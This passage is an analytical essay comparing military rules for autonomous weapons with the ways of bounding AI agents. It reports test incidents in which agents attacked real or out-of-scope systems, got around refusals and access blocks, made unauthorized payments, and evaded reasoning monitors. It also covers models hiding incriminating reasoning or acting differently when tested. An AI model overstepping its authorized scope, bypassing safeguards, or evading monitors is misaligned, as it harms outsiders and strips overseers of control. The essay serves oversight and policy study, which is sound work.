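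Anthropic says the models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. They ran without the cyber safeguards that released models have, as is usual in such tests. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* adds that no prompt stated which systems were in scope or limited where the models could look for the hidden data. Each incident involved a single agent that actively worked for 10 to 34 hours in one session.

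In these cases, nobody had set a bound on scope, and the isolation that might have made one unnecessary was missing by mistake. A list of permitted systems would probably have helped, but only partly, because the prompt gave Claude reason to think that everything it could reach was part of the exercise.

After the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, according to noze. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an automatic filter had flagged, and the search found no other case of similar or worse severity. A useful incident rate would divide the four incidents by the number of runs that had both the faulty internet connection and a reason to look beyond the simulation. Dividing by all 481 million transcripts would make the rate look reassuringly small.

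A bound can also be specific but wrong. OpenAI reports that Irregular, a company that tests its models, gave agents a fictional target whose name happened to match a real internet domain. These agents, too, had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. One model attacked the real website. The site matched the name the model had been given, much as the aircraft that the Patriot engaged met its criteria. Irregular has not identified any impact beyond that site's own data. Testers can avoid this problem by checking the names or by using an ending such as ".test", which internet standards reserve so that no real site can use it.

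AISI made a set-up error of its own in a later test. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a misconfiguration started two models further inside a simulated company network than AISI had intended. The models broke through the network in all 23 completed runs. The bound was again set wrongly, but AISI had turned off internet access, so the error distorted a test result instead of exposing people outside the test to an attack.

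The Medicare access in Australia and an incident Kumari mentions involving Meta's Muse Spark model are harder to classify. Neither Help Net Security's report on the first nor Kumari's on the second gives the agent's instructions, so it is unclear whether anyone had set a bound, or whether it was the right one.

In July 2026, OpenAI described a clearer violation, in which a long-running model had posted publicly against its instructions. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that the problem is not confined to agents whose job is to attack networks.

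In September, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. OpenAI considered these failures serious enough to give up the release date, and Punto Informatico links the decision to the kind of behaviour AISI had found in GPT-6 Astra. The description suggests that the model exceeded its bounds, but without knowing how those bounds were worded or how many tests were run, we can't rule out that unclear instructions caused some of the failures.

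### Tests of everyday work

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has the most relevant figures for agents doing office work. OpenAI gave its models tasks in email, messaging, sales and project-management software. It made mistakes easy by including ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but every task could be completed safely.

OpenAI ran the tests with and without a written confirmation policy, which tells the agent when it must get the user's approval, such as before a purchase. The figures below are the percentages of cases with a bad outcome.

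| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1 | 8.8 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Unauthorized outside message | 12.9 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Weakened security | 8.1 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Without the policy, the agent has to work out for itself when to ask, so the table comes close to comparing agents that were given no bound with agents that were given a written one. The written policy cut Sol's bad outcomes by 57% and its unauthorized transactions by about 80%. Astra's overall rate fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%.

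Astra without the policy also did better than Sol with it, so in these tests switching models helped more than adding the policy. But even with the policy, the agent would make about four unauthorized payments in every 100 as tricky as these (4.3%), which would still be far too many for the finance manager.

A company ran these tests on its own products, using tasks it designed to cause trouble, so the percentages do not predict how often an agent will go wrong in a normal office. The differences between columns are more informative than the percentages themselves. The evidence would be stronger if outside testers repeated the tests, particularly with tasks they chose themselves.

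OpenAI also tested how models react when something blocks them. In one test, a second model had just refused a command and told the agent not to try anything substantively similar. Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by submitting a similar command, and Astra never did. In another test, the obstacle was an ordinary warning or an "access denied" message. Sol looked for another way to do the task in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%, though the stakes were mostly low.

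The tasks differed, so the gap between 5% and 64% has more than one possible cause. But an explicit refusal with an instruction to stop probably leaves an agent less room for interpretation than an error message does. An agent may treat a bare "access denied" as one more technical problem to solve. Companies could improve their barriers with little effort by stating in the error message that the limit is intentional and naming the person who can lift it.

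In a third test, OpenAI planted a tempting shortcut outside the assigned target of some very difficult hacking problems. Sol mounted a substantial attack on it in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, though OpenAI cautions that this does not show that Astra would respect every boundary in practice. But a pre-release version of Astra, also without its cyber safeguards, attacked out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of AISI's simulated runs.

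OpenAI came closest to measuring normal use with a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, and such behaviour was very rare for both. Astra still sometimes used privileged access without clear approval, or gave automated programs broader permissions than they needed. OpenAI attributes misaligned coding behaviour largely to eagerness to finish the task and to reading instructions too permissively.

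Actual misbehaviour may have fallen by less than half, even though the flags halved. OpenAI identified misbehaviour by examining the models' written reasoning, and it also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning.

### Instructions and barriers

Some military limits are enforced externally, while others depend on obedience. A missile's fuel limits its range, but the rule that turned the American bombers back relied on the crews to obey it. A company that writes a similar rule into an AI agent's instructions has to consider whether the agent will obey as reliably as a bomber crew. The evidence from 2026 suggests that agents' reliability varies greatly between models and between tasks, so such a rule will often need external enforcement as well.

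Instructions and barriers are difficult to compare on one scale because they reduce different things. An instruction can reduce how often an agent attempts something forbidden. OpenAI's confirmation policy did this well for Sol but barely for Astra, and AISI's clearer wording did not eliminate Astra's attacks. A barrier may prevent harm even if it doesn't reduce the number of attempts. In AISI's September simulation, Astra completed its attack in more than a quarter of runs without affecting anyone outside the simulation. In July, with internet access on, unsanctioned actions reached the outside world in 10 runs.

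To compare rules and barriers fairly, testers would give the same agent the same tasks under four conditions: a written rule, a barrier, both and neither. They would count attempted and completed violations separately. AISI's two exercises don't provide a fair comparison because the models, instructions and tasks all changed between them.

Barriers can fail in the same three ways as instructions. A barrier may be missing, it may block the wrong things, or the agent may find a way through it. Configuration errors left Anthropic's and Irregular's evaluations without isolation, and the Hugging Face attackers escaped a test environment that was supposed to contain them. OpenAI responded to that attack by building more isolated test environments and restricting internet access.

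A persistent agent makes this last failure more likely. If each attempt has a 1% chance of finding a gap in a barrier, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. AISI found that its agents kept searching for a way through when the task was difficult. The barrier therefore needs an alarm that brings in a person, or shuts the agent down, after the first few attempts.

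The alarm should also not depend on the agent's cooperation. AISI discovered the July incident because its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system, and AISI then stopped every run within about an hour. A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning may catch a plan earlier, but OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade such monitors when testers asked it to carry out some kinds of sabotage. The two work better together, since an agent that hides its intentions still has to send data over the network to act on them.

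AISI concluded in July that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". AISI (2026) repeated the point in its October follow-up, but also investigated why the model had behaved as it did. Containment and the study of model behaviour are both necessary because barriers have drawbacks. AISI had left internet access on because agents without it could not have downloaded their tools, and the test would have been less realistic. It is now building finer controls meant to preserve that realism while restricting what the agents can reach.

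A company can often make the same kind of compromise, for example by letting a coding agent download software from approved sites and blocking the rest of the internet. Other bounds can't be enforced this way. An agent that answers customers has to be able to send email, and a credential that lets it send honest messages also lets it send misleading ones.

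## Where does the comparison with general AI agents fail?

A missile can only search, track, turn, explode or abort, and engineers can test each of these actions before anyone fires it. An AI agent that can run commands on a computer can also write new programs, so nobody can list everything it might do. Even if its developers limited it to 50 tools, a ten-step task would allow 50^10 different sequences of tool calls, or about 98 quadrillion.

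The American rules for testing weapons rely on testers being able to list a weapon's states. The Department of Defense's 2023 directive requires testers to identify any new "operating states" that a software change introduces. They may also have to retest the whole weapon if the change alters its "state transition matrix", which records how the weapon can move from one state to another. A weapon with 20 states has a matrix of 400 entries, which engineers can check one by one. An AI agent's state includes all the text it has read during the task, so nobody could draw up a matrix for it.

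In this respect an agent is more like a soldier than a missile. Armies rely on rules of engagement rather than listing everything a soldier might do. A principal can similarly restrict which records an agent may change and how much it may spend, whatever steps it takes. These limits cover unforeseen sequences of steps as long as somebody foresaw the kind of harm they lead to, but nobody foresaw the cracked pumps, so the agent paid for them.

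### Weapons run out and agents may not

A missile that hits the wrong ship cannot go on to hit another, and one that finds no ship soon runs out of fuel. An AI agent can keep working as long as somebody pays for the computer it runs on. It can start other agents to help it, and with access to outside servers it might run copies of itself that its principal could not stop or even count.

Still, an agent needs computing time, credentials and often money, and whoever supplies these can ration them. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026), a paper on military AI agents, applies this idea to groups of drones. Every action gets a score from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (fully irreversible), which counts against the drone's budget. A drone that uses up its budget must pause until a person authorizes more. In the paper's example, eight drones have 5 points each, or 40 in total, but the group may use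 only 25, so adding a ninth drone would not let the group do more irreversible damage.

A shared budget works for copies of an agent that the principal knows about. It would not cover the actions of a copy on someone else's server, whereas fuel limits every additional missile. The principal therefore has to prevent such copying, which missile designers never had to do.

One common military weapon, the mine, does persist, and its record is discouraging. Land mines have killed civilians for decades after the wars ended, and most states have joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. The US directive excludes mines, so it offers little guidance on weapons that outlast their purpose.

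### Changes between the test and the task

The directive is written for weapons that stay the same until engineers deliberately change them. Changes made after the first operational tests need more testing to check that critical safety features still work. An agent's behavior can change without its user doing anything, when a vendor updates the model, an administrator adds a tool, or a website the agent uses gets a new layout.

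If an agent depends on ten such parts, and each has a 5% chance of changing in a given week, the chance that none of them changes in four weeks is 0.95^40, or about 13%. A company that tested the agent a month ago is therefore probably running a slightly different one now.

On the other hand, software is much cheaper to retest than a missile. A company can run a thousand test tasks overnight, while every live missile test destroys the missile. Some vendors also let customers stay on a fixed version of a model for a time. Neither remedy is complete, because repeating a test only finds the faults its designers thought to look for, and an old model still has its known weaknesses.

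The Pentagon is trying to test and approve some weapons faster. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes an order of 28 September 2026 on weapons that shoot down or disable drones. The order bars the armed services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a "material change creates new risk". It also says approvers should grant interim approval when tests point to low or manageable risk, and commanders should weigh the danger of delay against that of using the weapon.

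That rule makes sense for a gun on a new mount, because an engineer can often predict whether the mount matters. With a language model, repeating the tests may be the only way to find out whether an update created a new risk. A company that copied the rule could skip a review and not learn that it was needed.

### Interpreting orders and noticing tests

Sahoo writes that "a waypoint-following drone cannot misinterpret an instruction", but an agent built on a language model has to interpret every order it gets, and it can revise that interpretation at each step of its reasoning. An enemy who plants a false report can therefore change what the agent does without altering the order. The order on record will still be authentic, so the misinterpretation will be visible only in the agent's behaviour.

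Commanders have always relied on people to interpret orders, and mission command depends on it. But commanders train with their officers and learn how each one interprets orders. A user may have only a week to learn how an agent interprets instructions before the vendor replaces the model.

Sahoo proposes replacing that familiarity with a test before deployment. Experienced operators write typical orders and record exactly what they mean by each one. A red team, people who play the enemy, then surrounds the orders with false intelligence and faulty sensor data. Evaluators compare the agent's understanding with the recorded meaning. The final score is an average over all the orders, so an agent that understood 99 orders perfectly and took the hundredth to mean its opposite would still score 0.99. It would be more informative to report the lowest score among the orders that involve force or,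 for an office agent, deleting data.

An agent may also behave differently when it detects a test, and AISI could not rule this out for GPT-6 Astra. A missile cannot detect a test, so its results on a test range should carry over to combat if conditions are similar. Armies hold unannounced inspections partly because soldiers can change their behavior when they know they are being tested. Sahoo proposes a similar check for agents called a control probe, a small, harmless correction that looks like any other command and arrives during real work. If the agent ignores the probe, the commander finds out before giving an important order.

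A probe tests everyday obedience well, but an agent might accept every small correction and still resist a large one. The comparison with soldiers also understates one risk from agents. While a soldier who fools an inspector is only one person, a model that behaves well only during tests will probably do so in every copy.

### Commanders and customers

The directive requires the armed services to certify that operators have trained on a weapon's capabilities and limits. Commanders must follow the law of war, and military courts can punish service members who disobey orders. By contrast, using a coding agent usually requires only an account. The user may also write the agent's bounds, approve them and run the agent, jobs that the directive divides among several officials.

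Military training is not always protective, however. The Patriot crew in Kuwait had learned to react quickly and trust their system. Many businesses have useful controls of their own, such as the accounting rule that the person who adds a supplier should not also pay it. A bank could easily require its staff to pass a test before they let an agent make payments. The comparison with a military unit is weakest for a self-employed programmer, who has no such structure.

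Companies also cannot borrow the military's standard of acceptable harm. The law of war permits an attack that will foreseeably harm civilians if the harm is not excessive relative to the expected military advantage. Accordingly, the directive defines minimizing failures as reducing the risk of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not as avoiding all risk by never attacking. A company has no comparable right to knowingly harm strangers to finish a job, so if it copies military procedures, it still has to set its own, stricter limit on harm to outsiders.

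### Choosing not to watch

Jamming can leave a drone crew with no way to intervene, but a company that leaves an agent alone overnight usually could have had someone watch it. If a night-shift supervisor costs $60 an hour and watches 20 agents for eight hours, supervision costs $24 per agent a night. A company that decides this is not worth paying has chosen to leave its agents unsupervised, and it cannot cite the military precedent as an excuse.

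Armed forces also sometimes choose radio silence, as they do with submarines, and they build some weapons to work alone because supervising each one would take too many people. The company's supervisor faces a similar limit. If each of the 20 agents takes 2,000 actions an hour, the supervisor would have to judge about 11 actions a second, which no one can do. The supervisor could only respond to alarms.

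Fast agents resemble the Phalanx gun, which acts before its crew can react. The military comparison is poor for an agent that reaches one risky step at three in the morning, because its principal, unlike a submarine captain on patrol, could have scheduled that step for office hours.

### Six ways to lose control

Sahoo lists six ways people can lose control of an agent, and claims in the introduction that each comes from a capability with "no analogue in traditional military automation". But the paper's summary of the six includes a limited precedent for one and a partial precedent for another. The last column below adds military cases from outside the paper.

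| Failure | What goes wrong | Precedent in older automation, according to Sahoo | Nearest military case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretive divergence | The agent understands an order differently from the operator | None | An ambiguous order sent the Light Brigade against the wrong guns in 1854 |
| Correction absorption | The agent accepts a correction but replans so that little changes | None | Nelson acknowledged a signal to break off the battle of Copenhagen in 1801 and fought on |
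| Belief resistance | The agent trusts its own evidence over the operator's judgment | None | Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, reported a 1983 missile warning as a false alarm |
| Commitment irreversibility | Many small steps add up to something nobody can undo | Limited | European armies mobilized step by step in 1914 |
| State divergence | The operator's picture of the agent goes out of date | Partial | A Predator crew thought their drone was flying its emergency mission |
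| Cascade severance | Agents treat each other's defensive reactions as threats | None | A Patriot targeted an F-16 in 2003, and the F-16 fired on its radar |

Sahoo's claim is strongest for the first three failures, because older military machines did not interpret sentences, change their plans to get around a correction, or weigh their own evidence against an operator's. It is weaker for cascades, since the Patriot's automatic classification helped start the exchange with the F-16. But that exchange involved only two parties and ended quickly, whereas Sahoo means a chain reaction through a whole group.

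All six have some precedent among people, but the remedies armies use on people mostly don't carry over to AI agents. A navy can court-martial an admiral who ignores a signal, which helps deter other admirals. Punishing a model would have no such effect, but engineers can change its beliefs directly. In Sahoo's "belief reset", they find every conclusion the agent drew from a compromised source, erase them and have the agent rebuild them from trusted sources.

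Petrov's case illustrates a risk in a related proposal by Sahoo, who wants agents to defer whenever an operator explicitly overrules them, whatever their evidence, unless deferring would break a built-in safety rule. This would keep the operator in charge, but an agent that was right would also have to give way. Sahoo tries to reduce this risk by requiring the agent to report the disagreement and show its evidence before it defers.

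To measure control during a mission, Sahoo scores each of the six dimensions from 0 to 1 and takes the lowest as the overall score. Above 0.8, the agents work normally. Between 0.4 and 0.6, they may take only reversible actions, and between 0.2 and 0.4, they need explicit permission for each action. Below 0.2, they switch to a safe behaviour planners chose beforehand. Software outside the agents enforces these restrictions.

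In an invented example of how this might work, eight drones are watching a river crossing when an enemy feeds them false sensor data. Three of them start to infer that an important target is nearby. The commander tells the drones to disregard the target, but one moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere. The overall score drops to 0.58, so the software limits the drones to reversible actions. A belief reset then restores control, and the drones are back to normal 22 minutes after the false data arrived.

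The arithmetic in this story is inconsistent. The score for corrections is the share of the intended change that happened, divided by a target. The target is effectively 1 at the start and after the reset but 0.6 during the crisis. With a target of 1 throughout, the overall score during the crisis would have been 0.40 instead of 0.58, on the border of the level where every action needs permission. The paper has no field data to show which target is right, and Sahoo acknowledges that the measures need calibration.

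The scheme also relies heavily on a working communications link. The operator has to state beliefs, send corrections and confirm a status report every 15 minutes. A drone that misses a report may take only reversible actions, so an enemy could prevent a strike by jamming the link. Sahoo recognizes this risk and calls it "denial-of-governance". This military proposal would therefore suit an office agent with a reliable connection better than a jammed drone.

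### The exemption for cyber operations

The directive excludes the military systems most similar to software agents, which are themselves software. The 2023 version does not apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities", and the Department of Defense included a similar exemption in the 2012 version. A program that broke into enemy networks and chose its own targets would therefore not need approval under the directive. The directive does cover the software inside an armed drone.

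In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), Pentagon official Michael Horowitz explained that several other policies already governed cyber systems and that the department saw no need to add a cyber requirement "at this time". He did not name the policies.

Some of the rules are public. The law of war applies to cyber operations, and military lawyers review cyber weapons for legality. Federal law requires the secretary of defense to notify the defence committees in Congress within 48 hours of a sensitive military cyber operation, and to send them the results of the legal reviews every quarter. A presidential memorandum from 2018, NSPM-13, lets the president delegate defined authority to the secretary for time-sensitive operations. Its text is classified, and later revisions may have changed how it works.

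These rules determine who may approve an operation, whether it is lawful and who is told about it afterwards. The public rules appear to have no equivalent of the directive's central provisions, which depend on who selected the target and require a weapon to stop when it cannot finish as intended. Secret rules may fill the gap, but companies have no access to them and so cannot learn from them.

Cyber tools can reasonably be treated separately, because a single directive for missiles and malicious software might suit neither, and secrecy matters more when an enemy can block a tool as soon as it knows how the tool works. But the exemption also means the department never had to explain publicly what a "geographic area" would be for a program on a network. Ending the exemption might change little, since the directive already doesn't require senior review for many non-lethal attacks on equipment.

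Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, is a rare public example of limits on such a program. Analysts widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has acknowledged making it. The worm had to work inside an Iranian uranium enrichment plant that was not connected to the internet, so its makers built the limits into the code. It sabotaged equipment only where it found a particular arrangement of industrial controllers. A copy on a USB stick erased itself after infecting three computers, and the worm stopped spreading after 24 June 2012.

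Stuxnet's target criteria seem to have worked, since the known physical damage was confined to Iran's enrichment programme. Its limit on copying did not contain the worm, which reached about 100,000 computers in many countries. The limit covered USB sticks, but the worm could also spread across local networks. An AI agent's principal could make the same mistake by limiting how many helpers the agent may start while still letting it launch copies through an ordinary cloud account.

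### What is easier with an agent

One difference that favours the agent is that it can usually pause. An aircraft burns fuel while it waits, but a company can save an agent's work, shut it down and resume later at the same step. The main exception is a task that is unsafe to leave half done, such as moving customer records between systems.

A company can also rehearse a task on a copy of its systems. By the rule of thumb applied to the database deletions, 300 rehearsals without an error would support an error rate below 1% on such tasks. An air force couldn't test a strike by first firing 300 missiles at a copy of the target. The error rate estimate holds only if the real task resembles the rehearsals and the agent doesn't behave differently when it recognizes a rehearsal.

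When an AI agent has a working connection, a separate program can inspect each action before it takes effect, and a person can watch the riskiest ones live. Jamming cuts off a drone crew's view just when supervision is most valuable. Agents have sometimes evaded monitors in tests, so monitors have to check what agents do as well as what they write about it.

The greatest advantage of overseeing general AI agents is that people can undo much of what they do. A coding agent limited to reversible actions could still do most of its work, whereas a strike drone under the same limit could not strike. If the agent that performs 16,000 actions a night held its roughly 128 irreversible ones until morning, a person spending two minutes on each could check them in a little over four hours. That is a long time, but far less than reviewing all 16,000 would take.

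Companies can make more actions reversible by delaying their effects. An email held for an hour before it leaves the company can still be cancelled, and so can a payment that the bank will not send until nine. The delay helps only if a person or an automated system checks the pending actions before they take effect. It also makes customers with urgent problems wait longer for a reply.

### Is the military record a good model?

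Human rights groups question whether armed forces should serve as a model. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the US directive "an inadequate response" to the ethical, legal, accountability and security concerns that autonomous weapons raise. It objects that the directive's standard of human judgment is vague, and argues that building trust requires more transparency about how the department reviews weapons, including who decides when a review is needed.

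The rules are also narrow. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic, which reviewed the directive with Human Rights Watch, points out that the United States has no government-wide policy on autonomous weapons and no policy on their use by police or border forces. Critics see the latest changes as a step backwards. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, argues that the memorandum ordering a new version of the directive pays only "lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties.

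Bloomberg's report, carried by NDTV, also mentions a strike on an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab that killed an estimated 120 children. The school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and the Pentagon announced an investigation. It is unclear whether AI was involved, so the strike is not evidence about autonomous weapons. But it shows how much harm an attack can do when civilians are next to a military site. If nobody will be watching during an attack, planners have to know beforehand that civilians are nearby.

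Defenders of military practice reply that the armed forces take these risks seriously and keep improving their procedures. A Joint Staff spokesperson told Bloomberg that the new targeting doctrine drew on years of exercises and wargames and put more emphasis on reducing harm to civilians. In 2023, Horowitz described the working group that prepares weapons reviews as a matter of "good governance", because it collects the information senior leaders need to decide responsibly. Defenders can also point out that the armed forces investigated the Patriot and Vincennes shootdowns and published findings that embarrassed them.

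Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft law that partly supports both sides. The Senate Armed Services Committee would make the directive's review process a legal requirement, which suggests that senators think the process is worth keeping. But the committee also specifies what human judgment requires, including supervision by operators, a way to intervene or stop the system, and records of how it selected targets. The draft law would create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. In the same draft, the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

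According to the Arms Control Association, the draft does not resolve how an operator would supervise or stop a weapon that is out of contact. It also relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to ensure that these weapons work as expected against an enemy who adapts, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Without enough testers, the new requirements could be met on paper without adequate testing.

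The critics are right that the directive doesn't prove military methods work. Nobody outside the armed forces can compare how many missions went well with how many harmed the wrong people, and the defenders mostly describe procedures, not results. The published accident reports are better evidence because they show how particular limits failed and what investigators recommended. But the published reports probably miss some failures, since those in secret operations are less likely to become public.

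The moral objection to autonomous weapons, that a machine should not decide whom to kill, does not apply to an agent that pays invoices. The objections about vague standards, secrecy and accountability still apply in full, and companies have fewer excuses than armed forces. An armed force can argue that publishing a weapon's limits would help an enemy defeat it. A company may need to hide some security details from attackers, but it can usually tell its customers and regulators what its agents may do, who approved that and how often the agents have gone wrong.
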